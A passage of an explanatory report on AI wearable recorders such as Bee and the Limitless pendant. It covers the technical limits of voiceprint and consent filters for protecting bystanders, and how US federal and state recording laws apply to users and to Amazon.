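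Raising the threshold lets through fewer bystanders but loses more of the user's own words. The table shows the size of both effects, assuming the similarity scores for the user and for everyone else form two bell curves of equal width.

| Threshold | Others' utterances wrongly kept, of 500 | User's utterances wrongly dropped, of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | 25 (5%) | 8 (2%) |
| Equal error rates | 16 (3.2%) | 13 (3.2%) |
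| The example above | 10 (2%) | 20 (5%) |
| Strict | 1 (0.2%) | 82 (21%) |

The strict setting reduces the number of stray utterances recorded from 10 to one, but it also loses another 62 of the user's own. A maker whose customers pay for a good record of their conversations has an obvious reason not to choose it.

Researchers often compare systems by their equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where both kinds of error are equally common. ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used voiceprint model from 2020, had an equal error rate of 0.87 percent on VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrity speech from YouTube. Newer models have roughly halved that. But VoxCeleb's clips last about eight seconds on average, and much of what people say at lunch lasts only one or two. With very short clips and background noise, error rates can be several times higher.

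If the equal error rate in a noisy restaurant were 10 percent, the same calculation would give a much worse result. Limiting the stray utterances to 10 would mean losing about 122 of the user's 400 utterances, nearly a third. The 10 percent is only an illustration, because neither Bee nor Amazon seems to have published an error rate for any of its recorders.

The errors would also affect some people more than others. The recorder would mistakenly record a sister who sounds like the user more often than a man with a deep voice, and it might miss half a conversation when the user has a cold.

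### Two things a filter cannot avoid

The software must analyse a voice before it can tell that the speaker has not agreed to be recorded. This may do little harm if only the user is enrolled, since the device can delete a stranger's voiceprint as soon as it has made the comparison. It is a bigger problem if the filter must also recognise people who have previously refused, because the recorder then has to store their voiceprints, which some US states regulate.

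A cruder method needs no voiceprint. The Limitless pendant combines its microphones to favour sound from one direction, so it picks up the person talking to the wearer more clearly than other sounds in a coffee shop, according to Pierce in *Limitless is a new AI tool for your meetings*. This could make strangers' speech harder to transcribe, but it does not protect the person the wearer is talking to.

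The user's own replies can also reveal what a friend said. Suppose the filter works perfectly and keeps only these lines from the user: "Oh no, when did you find out? Does Tom know? Of course you can stay with us." Anyone who reads them will learn that the friend has had bad news, may be hiding it from Tom and needs somewhere to stay. Software that summarises the conversation may also guess at what the friend said, perhaps recording an affair when the friend was talking about a debt. The filter will have removed the friend's words, which would have shown the mistake.

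Leaving out other people's voices also deprives the user of much of what the device is for. If a friend recommends a book, the transcript might contain only the user's reply, "Oh, I'd love that, who wrote it?" Bee's founders admitted to Android Authority that conversations would seem one-sided if Bee ignored other voices, and that it could be less effective.

Overheard strangers are a better case for filtering, because the user loses almost nothing when their speech is left out. The software would have to tell them apart from conversation partners. Besides loudness and direction, it could use timing, since people in a conversation take turns, while the couple at the next table talk regardless of what the user is saying. Makers also have their own reason to work on this, because irrelevant speech clutters the notes. On Limitless' *Roadmap*, a request to hide or remove television and music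 reached the "Planned" stage.

### The Limitless consent mode

When Limitless announced its pendant in April 2024, it described a feature called Consent Mode. According to Pierce, the software would detect a new voice and leave it out of the transcript until that person agreed aloud to be recorded.

A spoken yes is hard for software to use. The software has to match the answer to the right question, because the friend may be responding to something else. It also has to recognise the same voice for the rest of the meal. "Sure, go ahead" lasts about a second, but the pendant uses 20 seconds of speech to label a voice. Consent Mode would therefore have had to make more mistakes at first or prompt the friend to keep talking.

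Each additional person who agrees makes the filter slightly more likely to keep a stranger's speech, because it keeps any utterance that resembles an enrolled voice. With only the user enrolled, 10 of the 500 utterances got through. If nine friends also enrolled, the chance that a stranger's utterance matches at least one voice would rise from 2 percent to 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent, and about 91 of the 500 would get through. This calculation assumes that the mistakes are independent and that the software checks every utterance against all ten voices. Checking only the voices of people who are present would reduce the errors much further, but it would require a way to determine who was there.

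Limitless probably never released Consent Mode. At launch, The Tech Outlook's *Limitless Pendant* listed it among the features due "soon". It later appeared on Limitless' *Feature Ideas*, where customers could vote for it, and the company's roadmap listed it as "Under Consideration", with 99 votes. Limitless did release voice identification, which had about 1,300 votes.

Limitless did not choose features by votes alone, since it also shipped longer storage for meetings, which had only 30 votes. But a poll of customers is a poor way to measure demand for a feature that mostly benefits other people, because the people being recorded had little reason to visit the page and vote.

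Limitless therefore built much of the technology that a consent filter needs, and used it to label speakers. In Liou's *Talking to Someone Wearing the Pendant*, an article for bystanders, the company warns that the pendant may capture people who are just nearby, that the app may help the pendant's owner recognise them across recordings, and that Limitless may use the information to train AI models.

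Limitless had a rule instead of a filter. Liou tells wearers to switch the pendant off at once if anyone refuses, and afterwards to delete any recording of people who don't agree, including strangers whom the pendant picked up by accident. The first instruction is easy to follow, but the second would require wearers to search the day's recordings for strangers and delete whatever they said.

Meta bought Limitless in December 2025. Siroker, Limitless' co-founder and chief executive, wrote in *Limitless has been acquired by Meta* that the company had stopped selling the pendant on 5 December but would support existing customers throughout 2026. Limitless' *Help Center* lists articles on consent, deletion and lost pendants, but none on Consent Mode. Irina Raicu's complaint that the mode was off by default was fair, but the mode was probably never available to buyers.

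### Pausing in certain places or on certain topics

A recorder can also protect bystanders by stopping altogether. Bee listed "Geo and Topic Fencing" among its future plans on its Pioneer page. The feature would let users mark places where Bee pauses automatically and name topics it should never process.

Place limits are fairly simple. The user marks a clinic on a map, and the app pauses the recorder when the phone's location falls inside the marked area. The app doesn't need to analyse anyone's voice, and the pause protects everyone in the waiting room. But a phone's location can be wrong by tens of metres indoors, so the app might miss a clinic on the floor above a café.

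The larger weakness is that users must think of the places themselves. Limitless advises wearers not to record in sensitive spaces such as a doctor's office or a bank, and a maker could turn this advice into default settings. Even good defaults would miss most private conversations, which happen in places such as kitchens and cars.

Topic limits are much harder. Software can't tell that two people are discussing an illness until it has processed some of what they said, so Bee's idea of topics that "should never be processed" can't work literally. In practice, a topic limit would delete text soon after the software produced it. It would also need to delete earlier text, because a friend may reveal a diagnosis in the first sentence, before the software has recognised the subject. A user who blocked health altogether would also lose their doctor's instructions, which are among the most useful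 things to have in writing.

### Keeping everything on the phone

If the phone did all the processing, Amazon's servers would never receive the friend's words, and the friend would no longer depend on attestations or on a key that servers hold for up to seven days. Ethan Sutin told Android Authority in January 2025 that Bee hoped to run entirely on users' devices once language models became small enough.

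Local processing would protect the friend from Amazon and from anyone who broke into its servers, but the user would still have a full transcript. It is most useful to bystanders when combined with a filter. A voiceprint model is far smaller than a language model, so a phone could discard strangers' speech first and send only the rest to a server for summarising. This design would not require better language models.

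Limitless stored recordings in the cloud and had little interest in keeping data local. Its roadmap listed a local-only storage option for the pendant as "Unlikely to Build", although that option had slightly more votes than Consent Mode.

### What happened to Bee's plans

Bee's earlier plan to record only people who consented would have required them to agree aloud, according to Entrepreneur's *Amazon Is Acquiring Bee, an AI Wearable Startup*. The startup was still working on the topic and place limits in July 2025, as Amazon was buying it. The Pioneer page still describes those limits and local models as future plans. It also mentions a Black Friday sale and an early Android app that didn't exist in January 2025, so Bee had probably not finished the limits or the local models by November 2025.

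None of these protections seems to have reached the Frontier or the Eclipse. A consent filter or a place limit would have addressed Jeff Williams's criticism much better than the automatic shutoff and reminders that Amazon cited to Bishop. Siegler's Frontier also made notes on what relatives wanted, which a recorder that left out other people would not have done. In the summer of 2026, Korshakov was still describing models that ran on servers.

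Amazon does not appear to have announced that it has dropped the plans, so some may still arrive in an update. Location-based limits would be the easiest to add, since the app can already use the phone's location.

### Letting bystanders refuse

All of these methods depend on choices that the user or the maker has made in advance. A bystander could instead have a direct way to say no. The simplest would be a standard phrase, such as "stop recording", that any recorder had to obey, whoever said it. Bystanders would need no app, and the software already processes speech. But they would have to know about the recorder first, and someone could use the phrase as a prank to switch off a device that its user relies on.

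A phone could broadcast a short Bluetooth code meaning "do not record me". This would work even for people who never noticed the recorder. Makers would all have to agree on the code, and it would have to change often so that shops couldn't use it to track people. Bluetooth also passes through thin walls, so one person's phone could stop every recorder in a café and perhaps some next door. The recorder could instead drop only that person's speech, but then it would have to match voices to phones.

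Some people may prefer not to rely on the maker. In 2020, researchers at the University of Chicago built a bracelet that jams nearby microphones with ultrasound, which most people cannot hear. It would disrupt a nearby phone call as well as a Bee recording.

Online meetings have a working system for refusals. Like Teams, Webex can ask everyone for consent, and Webex's *Explicit consent in meetings* explains that anyone who doesn't agree goes into a read-only mode where they can listen. This keeps the objector's voice out of the transcript by removing them from the discussion. The same rule would be odd at a dinner table, where a guest who objected would have to stay silent so that the recorder could keep running.

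## When does the user break recording laws?

Whether a user breaks the law depends on who was talking, where they were and what they knew. A user who records lunch with a friend in New York is almost certainly acting legally, but could commit a crime by recording dinner in California without telling the guests. Users have to obey both federal law and state laws, some of which are stricter.

### The federal Wiretap Act

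The federal Wiretap Act of 1968 forbids people to intentionally *intercept* an *oral communication*. Both terms have technical meanings in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for the Act.

*Interception* means the "aural or other acquisition" of a communication's contents with a device. The definition does not mention storage, so it applies whether or not anyone keeps a recording. Contents include any information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of what someone said, so both a summary and a recording can contain them.

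Speech counts as an *oral communication* only if the speaker shows that they expect nobody to be intercepting it and the circumstances justify that expectation. Two people talking quietly in a parked car would probably qualify, but someone shouting into a phone on a train would not.

The ban and its exceptions are in the U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023). The most relevant exception is one-party consent, which requires an outsider to get a participant's agreement before recording. A user having lunch with a friend is a participant, so under federal law the user's own agreement is enough, even if the friend objects strongly to the Frontier.

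The user's consent covers only conversations the user takes part in. If the device picks up a couple talking at the next table, neither of them has consented to the recording. One-party consent does not cover their speech if it counts as an oral communication. In its findings for the 1968 Act, Congress wrote that when no party has consented, only a court should be able to authorise an interception.

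Federal protection for overheard strangers depends on how private their conversation was. *Kee v. City of Rowlett* (2001) concerned a microphone police hid at a grave. The federal appeals court considered how loudly people spoke, who was close enough to hear them, and whether a listener needed technology to hear them. The last factor could matter for the Frontier because its noise filtering might recover a remark the user could not have heard unaided.

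The user must also have acted intentionally. Someone who switches on a Frontier to remember a friend's news can argue that it recorded a nearby couple's conversation by accident. That argument is persuasive if the device picked up a stray sentence, but less so if the user has been reading strangers' remarks in the transcripts for months and still wears the device to the same café.

### Recording in order to do wrong

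One-party consent does not protect someone who intercepts a conversation "for the purpose of committing any criminal or tortious act". A tort is a wrong for which one person can sue another. A user who records a friend's confession to an affair in order to blackmail the friend breaks federal law, even though the user took part in the conversation.

It is less clear whether the recording itself can count as the wrongful act. If it can, a user who secretly records a dinner in violation of California law might also lose the federal exception and so commit a federal felony.

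Courts have mostly rejected this idea. In *Caro v. Weintraub* (2010), a man had secretly recorded a family conversation on an iPhone. A federal appeals court held that the exception for wrongful purposes applies only when the person recording intends a crime or tort separate from the recording itself. The Greater Boston Chamber of Commerce (2025) made a similar argument in a brief to another appeals court, and added that Congress had blackmail and espionage in mind. The Chamber represents businesses that would benefit from a narrow exception, but its reading fits the text. People who wear a Bee because they forget things are not recording in order to commit a tort.

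### What stricter states protect

Most states follow the federal rule and let participants record their own conversations. The exceptions are usually called all-party consent states, although their laws differ in which conversations they protect and what counts as consent.

California, Washington and Illinois protect only private conversations. Under section 632 of the California Penal Code, a conversation is confidential if the circumstances reasonably indicate that any party wants it to stay among the parties, unless the parties may reasonably expect someone to overhear or record it.

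The California Supreme Court held in *Flanagan v. Flanagan* (2002) that a conversation is confidential if a party reasonably expects that nobody is overhearing or recording it, even if that party wouldn't mind the other person repeating it later. A book recommendation at a private dinner can therefore be confidential, just as a medical diagnosis can.

According to the Digital Media Law Project's *Washington Recording Law*, Washington's courts decide whether a conversation is private by considering what the speakers intended, whether they could reasonably expect privacy, where they were and whether anyone else was present. The Illinois Compiled Statutes' *Definitions* similarly protect conversations that at least one party meant to be private, if the circumstances justify expecting privacy.

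Massachusetts and Oregon protect more speech because neither state makes the speaker prove an expectation of privacy, which matters a good deal for strangers in a restaurant. The Massachusetts General Court's *Interception of wire and oral communications* defines oral communication as speech, with an exception for radio broadcasts. Oregon's rule covers any face-to-face conversation, with exceptions for settings such as public meetings and classes.

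### Consent, knowledge and notice

Few of these laws require every person to say yes. Section 632 does not apply to someone if all parties know that person is recording. A guest who knows the Bee is on and keeps talking has little basis for a claim in California, even if they never agreed aloud.

Massachusetts forbids secret recording, so it is also enough there that people know they are being recorded. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press cites *Curtatone v. Barstool Sports* (2021), in which an interviewer lied to a mayor about who he was. The state's highest court ruled that the recording was not secret because the mayor knew about it.

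Illinois forbids only "surreptitious" recording, meaning recording by stealth, deception or concealment. A user who puts the Frontier on the table and explains it is not recording surreptitiously. Recording with the Frontier under a sleeve might be surreptitious, although the user could say they wore long sleeves for the cold and weren't hiding it. The device's light could help show that the recording was open, but only if the person being recorded could see it and knew what it meant.

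In Oregon, nobody may use a device to obtain any part of a face-to-face conversation unless all participants "are specifically informed" that it is being obtained. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *House Bill 2129* (2023) reprinted and amended this rule. For phone calls, one participant's consent is enough.

Project Veritas, a group known for undercover videos, argued that the Oregon rule violated the constitutional right to free speech. A panel of 11 federal judges on the Ninth Circuit upheld the rule in *Project Veritas v. Michael Schmidt* (2025). The majority agreed that recording conversations for journalism is protected speech, but found that Oregon had a significant interest in people knowing when somebody is recording them. It also found the rule narrow enough, because the rule applied regardless of subject or viewpoint and left journalists other ways to work.

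Two judges dissented, partly because the rule applies even where nobody could reasonably expect privacy. The Supreme Court later declined to take the case, according to The Corvallis Advocate's *U.S. Supreme Court Turns Down Conservative Group’s Case*. A Bee user in Oregon is therefore unlikely to succeed with a free speech defence, particularly for notes about a private lunch.

### Why lists of all-party states disagree

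Guides to recording law often list 11, 12 or 13 all-party states. Nine are on nearly every list: California, Florida, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts, Montana, New Hampshire, Pennsylvania and Washington. Another five appear on only some lists, depending on the criteria used.

A careful count of the states that require everyone's consent to record could reach any total from nine to 14, because some states are hard to classify. Oregon counts for in-person conversations but not for phone calls, while Nevada counts only for phone calls. In Connecticut, someone who secretly records their own phone call may be sued but not criminally charged. Delaware has two statutes that conflict. Michigan's statute appears to require everyone's consent, but its courts have allowed participants to record.

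Recording laws also change. According to the Illinois State Bar Association (2015), Illinois had no eavesdropping statute for nine months in 2014, until the governor signed a new one that December. The Massachusetts General Court's *Bill H.1935* would let one party consent for everybody, but the state's statute had not been amended to allow this as of late July 2026. Users are better off checking the rule for the kind of conversation they want to record than relying on a list of states.

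### Does deleting the audio help?

Amazon promises never to store the audio, so a user might argue that no recording exists and that laws against recording therefore don't apply. Whether this argument works depends on which verb the statute uses for the prohibited act.

| Law | What it forbids without the required consent or notice | Would deleting the audio be a defence? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Wiretap Act | Acquiring the contents with a device | No |
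| Oregon, in person | Obtaining any part of a conversation with a device | Almost certainly not |
| Illinois | Secretly transmitting or recording one's own conversation, or also overhearing someone else's | Probably not |
| Washington | Intercepting or recording with a device designed to record or transmit | Probably not |
| Massachusetts | Secretly hearing or recording with a device | Probably not |
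| California, in person | Eavesdropping or recording with a device | Possibly, for the user's own conversations |
| California, mobile calls | Intercepting or receiving a call and recording it | Possibly |

Deleting the audio after transcription does not avoid interception under federal law, because the device has already acquired the words as people spoke. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Definition—"Intercept"* defines interception more narrowly than the statute's text might allow, but still includes acquiring a communication with a device while it is happening, as live transcription does. Oregon's law uses the word "obtain", which is at least as broad.

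The Illinois Compiled Statutes' *Elements of the offense; affirmative defense* forbids outsiders to intercept, record or transcribe electronic messages, but leaves out "transcribes" when it covers conversations. A defendant's lawyer could argue that the omission was deliberate. But Illinois also forbids secretly "transmitting" a private conversation, and the user would still need to explain why Bee's devices send what they pick up to a phone.

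This defence has its best chance in California. Section 632 forbids a person to "eavesdrop upon or record" a confidential communication. "Eavesdrop" plainly covers a device that listens to strangers, even if it keeps nothing. But people do not normally eavesdrop on conversations they are part of, so a case about the user's own dinner conversation would probably depend on whether the device "records" it.

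The user could compare Bee to a guest who takes very fast notes, which is legal and also produces text. Courts also tend to resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. But the guest listens with their own ears, while section 632 is about electronic devices. The California Supreme Court drew a similar line in *Ribas v. Clark* (1985) between repeating a conversation later and letting an unannounced second listener, human or mechanical, hear it live.

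A prosecutor could also argue that a searchable transcript does what people fear from a recording. This is a stronger argument than saying that software must hold some sound in memory to transcribe it, because a digital hearing aid also holds sound for a few thousandths of a second and nobody would call it a recorder. Amazon also weakens the user's case by calling the activity "a recording" in its promise about the permission prompt.

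In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a federal judge in California let a claim go ahead over Google software that transcribed customer service calls as people spoke. The callers sued under a different section of the law, on wiretapping, and Google was not one of the people talking, so the ruling did not settle whether a participant records a conversation by keeping only a transcript. A California court would probably reject the deletion defence, but a user cannot be confident of either result.

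### Hearing aids and memory aids

Federal law and the laws of California, Illinois and Massachusetts make exceptions for hearing aids. The federal exception also covers a "similar device" that brings a person's hearing up to normal but no further. A user who is hard of hearing could reasonably argue that live captions qualify, because they convey what others nearby can already hear.

Bee is a harder case because it keeps the text. People with normal hearing don't get a transcript of a dinner conversation, so a judge might accept the captions but not the saved text. Section 632 is even more specific, exempting devices that let people with impaired hearing hear ordinary sounds.

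These exceptions do not mention memory problems. A user who has had a stroke may need the recording more than anyone else in the conversation, but in an all-party state still has to tell the others that they are being recorded.

### Lunch in New York and dinner in California

Suppose the user records a lunch with a friend in Manhattan without mentioning the Frontier. New York makes it a crime for someone who isn't present to overhear or record a conversation with a device without the consent of at least one party. The user is present and has consented, so the recording is legal under both New York and federal law. The result would change if the user planned to blackmail the friend, but few other facts would affect it.

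Suppose the user invites three guests to dinner at home in Oakland and again says nothing. The guests can reasonably expect the conversation to be private, and none of them has agreed to a recording. Recording them is *probably illegal*. The main doubt is whether a transcript without audio counts as a recording. If the user says at the door, "I'm wearing my Bee, it writes down what we say," and everyone stays, the recording is almost certainly legal.

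A restaurant would be less clear. California's law excludes conversations whose participants may reasonably expect someone to overhear or record them, which the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press simplifies to conversations in public places. The exclusion covers a packed bar, but not obviously a booth in a half-empty restaurant where two people lower their voices whenever the waiter comes over.

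Recording the same dinner without warning the guests might be legal at the user's home in Oregon. The state exempts "subscribers or members of their family" who obtain conversations in their own homes. The wording seems to come from telephone law, and a guest could argue that owning a Bee doesn't make someone a subscriber. The exemption wouldn't cover the user at a friend's house in Portland.

### A call from New York to California

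On Sunday, the user is in New York and calls a friend in Los Angeles on a phone with an Eclipse attached to the back. New York would allow the recording, but California might not.

The California Supreme Court considered a similar conflict in *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006). A brokerage's office in Georgia, a one-party state, had recorded calls with clients in California without telling them. The court applied California's rule but did not make the company pay damages for past calls, because the company could reasonably have thought that Georgia's law protected it. That belief is harder to defend now, twenty years after the ruling.

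California has a separate rule for calls involving mobile phones, which applies to most calls an Eclipse records. California Penal Code *§ 632.7* forbids intercepting or receiving such a call and intentionally recording it without everyone's consent. The call does not have to be confidential, according to the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA)*, so the rule covers even a conversation about flight times.

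A lower court had decided that this rule applied only to outsiders, since people on a call receive each other's words with permission. The California Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Smith v. LoanMe* (2021), according to Akin Gump's *California Supreme Court Increases Privacy Protections for Covered Cellular Communications*. Someone on the call can therefore break the rule too.

If the user doesn't tell the friend, this call is *probably illegal under California law*, though this is less certain than for the dinner. Section 632.7 applies only if the call is recorded and has no separate ban on eavesdropping, so the deletion argument is strongest here. The friend might also have trouble suing in California, because a court there would need authority over a defendant in New York. *Kearney* concerned a large business, so a judge might weigh the two states' interests differently for a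 private call between friends.

For a call with relatives in several states, the safe course is to follow the strictest state's rule. Amazon's prompt about "call participants" fits this situation if the user acts on it. One sentence about the recording at the start of the call is enough.

### An office in Washington

A manager in Seattle wears a Frontier to a closed-door meeting with four colleagues. The Revised Code of Washington's *Privacy, Violating Right of* (2023) forbids intercepting or recording a private conversation without the consent of everyone in it. Instead of getting consent, a participant can announce to all the others, in any reasonably effective way, that the conversation is about to be recorded or transmitted. Any recording must include the announcement.

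If a transcript makes the meeting a recorded conversation, a transcript containing "My Bee is on" should meet this condition, even though Bee deletes all the audio, including the announcement. A strict reader might conclude from the deletion that no Bee user can meet the condition, but that would treat the device as a recorder during the meeting and not during the announcement. If text doesn't count as a recording, the meeting isn't recorded either, and the manager only has to announce that the device transmits it.

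The manager would break the law only if a court decided both that capturing sound for a few seconds is recording and that the announcement must be kept as audio. The statute neither requires nor rules out the second conclusion.

In practice, the manager has to press the button before making the announcement, because the transcript will not include anything said before the device was on. The announcement should still come before the meeting begins, because it has to announce a recording that is "about to" happen. The manager needs to repeat it for anyone who arrives late.

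On the free plan, which provides no transcripts, the summary of a budget meeting may well omit the announcement about the recorder. The manager can avoid this problem by asking each colleague for permission, because the statute requires an announcement to be recorded but doesn't require this of actual consent. An email in which all four agree would be better evidence than a recorded announcement or spoken permission.

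Recording the meeting is *probably legal* if the manager clearly announces it or gets actual consent. If the manager says nothing, it is *probably illegal*, and pointing to the light would not be a reliable defence. Washington accepts a "readily apparent or obvious" recorder as consent only for journalists who are gathering news.

Colleagues who know about the Bee may have consented by continuing to talk. In *State v. Townsend* (2002), the Washington Supreme Court held that a man had implicitly consented to the recording of messages he sent by computer, because he must have known that the recipient's computer would store them. A team that sees its manager's Bee transcripts every Monday is in a similar position, but a new employee who doesn't yet know about the recordings is not.

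Conversations at desks in an open-plan office may not be private, particularly if a dozen people can hear them. But two colleagues who step into the corridor to discuss somebody's resignation have shown they want privacy. If a Bee user joined them with the device still running from a meeting, it would record them too.

### The couple at the next table

Suppose a Frontier records a couple arguing about money in a busy restaurant, and the user never speaks to them. This is probably legal in most states. The user's consent doesn't count because they aren't part of the conversation, but if the couple speak loudly enough for other tables to hear, federal law probably doesn't protect the conversation. The laws of California, Washington and Illinois probably don't either.

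The answer could be different if the couple sit in a quiet corner and whisper, because their expectation of privacy is then much stronger and the user still has no consent from either of them. Much would depend on whether the user meant to capture their argument. Moving the Frontier to the edge of the table to pick up their voices better would be strong evidence of intent.

Recording a couple's loud conversation in a Boston restaurant is legally risky. Massachusetts forbids secretly recording speech, whether or not the speaker expected privacy, and a couple who don't know about the device can't have consented. The offence must be wilful, so a user who recorded them by accident has a defence. The same recording is a problem in Oregon because nobody has told the couple they are being recorded, and a restaurant is not one of the public events where the state allows open recording. In both states,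 deliberately recording strangers is probably illegal even if everyone nearby could hear them.

That is a strange result for someone who merely sat near a noisy table, and this kind of case troubled the dissenting judges in *Project Veritas*. But it does address a real difference between a diner who overhears an argument and a device that can preserve it.

### A recorder left running

In the last case, the recording begins legally. The user is at a party in New York with a Frontier clipped to a jacket, hangs the jacket on a chair, and goes outside for half an hour. The other guests keep talking, soon about the user, so the silence timer never stops the recorder.

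Once the user leaves, they are no longer a party to the conversation. If they left the jacket there to find out what people would say, the recording is clearly illegal under federal law unless one of the guests had agreed to it. New York's exception for people who are present no longer applies either. This is the easiest of the six cases to decide, because secretly leaving a microphone in a room is what people usually mean by bugging it.

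If the user forgot the jacket, the recording is probably not a crime, because the user did not intend to capture the conversation. But a user who realises outside that the Frontier is still running, and decides to leave it, is now recording on purpose.

Federal law also forbids people to use or disclose what they know, or have reason to know, came from an illegal interception. If the user recorded a conversation by accident, the recording may not have been illegal, and then reading it in the app the next morning would not break this rule. But a user who sends excerpts to a friend will find it harder to persuade anyone that the recording was an accident. Deleting the conversation unread is the sensible choice, unless a lawsuit already seems likely and the user has a duty to preserve it.

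The case is less clear when guests agreed to the Bee earlier in the evening, since one guest's consent could cover the conversation under both federal and New York law. But in *Watkins v. L.M. Berry* (1983), a federal appeals court decided that an employee who had agreed to let her employer monitor her sales calls had not agreed to let it monitor her personal ones. Similarly, a guest who agreed to let the user remember a shared conversation did not obviously agree to let the user hear what people said in private afterwards.

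A guest who noticed the light on the jacket and kept talking might have given implied consent. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Exceptions to the Prohibitions* accepts such consent, but it expects somebody to have received notice, and its examples are security devices in banks and apartment buildings, which are a poor match for a forgotten wristband.

### Penalties

The maximum penalties are severe for something a person can do by pressing a button before dinner.

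| Law | Maximum criminal penalty for a first offence | What the recorded person can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Federal | Five years in prison and a fine | Actual damages plus the offender's profits, or $100 a day or $10,000, whichever is greatest |
| California, section 632 | A year in county jail or a term in state prison, and $2,500 per violation | $5,000 per violation or three times actual damages, whichever is greater |
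| Washington | 364 days in jail and $5,000 | Actual damages, or $100 a day up to $1,000, plus legal fees |
| Illinois | One to three years in prison and a fine | Actual and punitive damages |
| Massachusetts | Five years in state prison and $10,000 | Actual damages, with a minimum of $1,000 or $100 a day, plus punitive damages and legal fees |
| Oregon | 364 days in jail and $6,250 | Nothing under the recording rule itself |

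The federal fine can reach $250,000, according to the Congressional Research Service. A first-time offender who secretly recorded a dinner would be very unlikely to receive a fine close to that.

A civil suit in California is a more realistic worry, because under section 637.2 of the California Penal Code the person suing does not have to show any actual damage. If the three guests in Oakland each sued and won, the user would owe at least $15,000. At least one federal court has indicated that a person may be entitled to $5,000 for every unlawfully recorded call, according to Plaintiff Magazine's *California's Invasion of Privacy Act*. On that basis, a user who secretly recorded a weekly call with one friend for a year could owe $260,000. A judge might well look for a way to avoid such a result between friends, but there is no obvious one in the statute.

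### How often anyone enforces these laws

Cases against ordinary people who record their friends appear to be rare. In the *Project Veritas* ruling, the Ninth Circuit described prosecutions under Oregon's rule as "very infrequent", with so few that courts have hardly explained what "specifically informed" means. California's law produces a lot of litigation, but mostly against businesses. Steptoe's *A Common Sense Fix to California's Invasion of Privacy Act* reports thousands of lawsuits and arbitration demands over common website features such as chatbots and cookies.

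People may break these laws often even though there are few known cases. Most bystanders never learn of a secret recording, and those who do may shout at the user or end the friendship rather than report it. Police also have little reason to investigate private gatherings such as dinner parties.

In exceptional cases, people have been prosecuted for secret recordings. In 2001, the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the conviction of Michael Hyde, a driver who had secretly recorded police officers during a traffic stop. Maryland charged Linda Tripp in 1999 for recording a phone call with Monica Lewinsky, then dropped the case after a judge excluded important evidence. Both recordings became known because Hyde used his in a complaint about the officers and Tripp used hers in a national scandal.

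California's legislature passed a bill in 2026 to penalise people who use smart glasses to record others without permission in places generally considered private, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, according to LAist's *Newsom vetoes measure that would have penalized the use of smart glasses* (2026). The veto left the existing rules on confidential conversations in place.

For most users, the legal risk therefore begins when they try to use a transcript against someone. Suppose a tenant in California secretly records a private conversation in which the landlord promises to return a deposit, and produces the transcript in court. If the recording was illegal, section 632 generally prevents the tenant from using it to prove the promise. But the landlord can use it to prove that the tenant recorded illegally, and claim $5,000.

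## What legal claims could a bystander bring against Amazon?

A bystander has no contract with Amazon, so they would have to sue under a statute rather than rely on the promises Amazon makes to its customers. The most likely statutes are wiretap laws, Illinois's law on voiceprints, and privacy laws that let people see or delete data about themselves. Nobody appears to have sued Amazon over a Bee device. But the Frontier has been on sale only since October 2026, and people are already suing the makers of similar software for meetings and phone calls.

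A wiretap claim against Amazon could well survive a motion to dismiss, but its outcome is uncertain. A voiceprint claim could be strong in Illinois if Bee's software makes voiceprints of people other than the device's owner. A bystander's demand to see or delete a transcript in a friend's account would probably fail.

### A listener or a tool?

In the Oakland example, the user records three dinner guests without telling them. Each guest can probably sue the user for $5,000, but few people want to sue a friend, and Amazon has far more money. To win against Amazon under the same California law, a guest would have to show that Amazon itself intentionally eavesdropped on or recorded a confidential conversation without everyone's consent.

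Amazon could argue that it only supplied a tool, and that a company that makes tape recorders isn't eavesdropping when somebody hides one under the dinner table. But a tape recorder sends nothing to its manufacturer, whereas Amazon's servers receive at least the text of what the guests said, and perhaps the audio.

In cases about software that businesses use to record calls, meetings and website visits, judges have also had to decide whether the software company is an extension of the customer using it or a separate listener. The cases depend on this because the law doesn't treat people as wiretapping their own conversations. The law firm WSGR describes two approaches that courts have taken to California's wiretap law.

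Under the *extension test*, the company counts as an extension of its customer, much like a tape recorder, unless it uses the conversation for its own purposes. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), a federal judge applied this test to a firm that recorded how visitors used a diet company's website. The firm kept the data on its own servers, but only for its customer to analyse, and the judge dismissed the wiretap claim.

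The *capability test* requires only that the company be able to use the conversation for its own purposes, even if it never does. A federal judge adopted this test in *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), reasoning that California's wiretap statute has a separate clause against using intercepted information, so the clauses against listening would add little if they also required use.

The capability test is much easier for a bystander to meet, because outsiders rarely know what a company does with its data. It also covers a company that listens now and decides later what to do with the results. But almost anyone who runs a server could reprogram it to keep and analyse what passes through, so a judge who applied the test loosely would treat an ordinary voicemail provider as a wiretapper.

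### The cases against Google and Otter

The best-known ruling on AI software under the capability test is *Ambriz v. Google*. The plaintiffs had called businesses such as Verizon and Hulu, and Google's software transcribed the calls live and suggested replies to staff. Google argued that its terms barred it from training AI models on the calls without the business's permission. In February 2025 the judge rejected that defence because the terms implied that Google could use the calls if a business agreed. Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025) explains that the ability to use the data was enough to make Google a third party, even without proof that it had done so.

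That ruling only allowed the callers to continue. No later decision in the case appears to have settled whether Google broke the law.

Other judges have reached similar results. In *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, a judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California let Eliza Taylor continue her suit against ConverseNow, whose AI had handled her call to Domino's. National Law Review reports that the judge used the capability test. But the law is far from settled. In May, Holland & Knight (2026) surveyed the first rulings on AI listening tools and found that both plaintiffs and defendants had won some.

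The suit against Otter.ai is closer to Bee, because Otter's customers use its software to record and transcribe other people in meetings. The original complaint, *Brewer v. Otter.ai*, dates from August 2025. The plaintiffs allege that Otter records non-subscribers without first getting their consent and trains its speech recognition on what they say.

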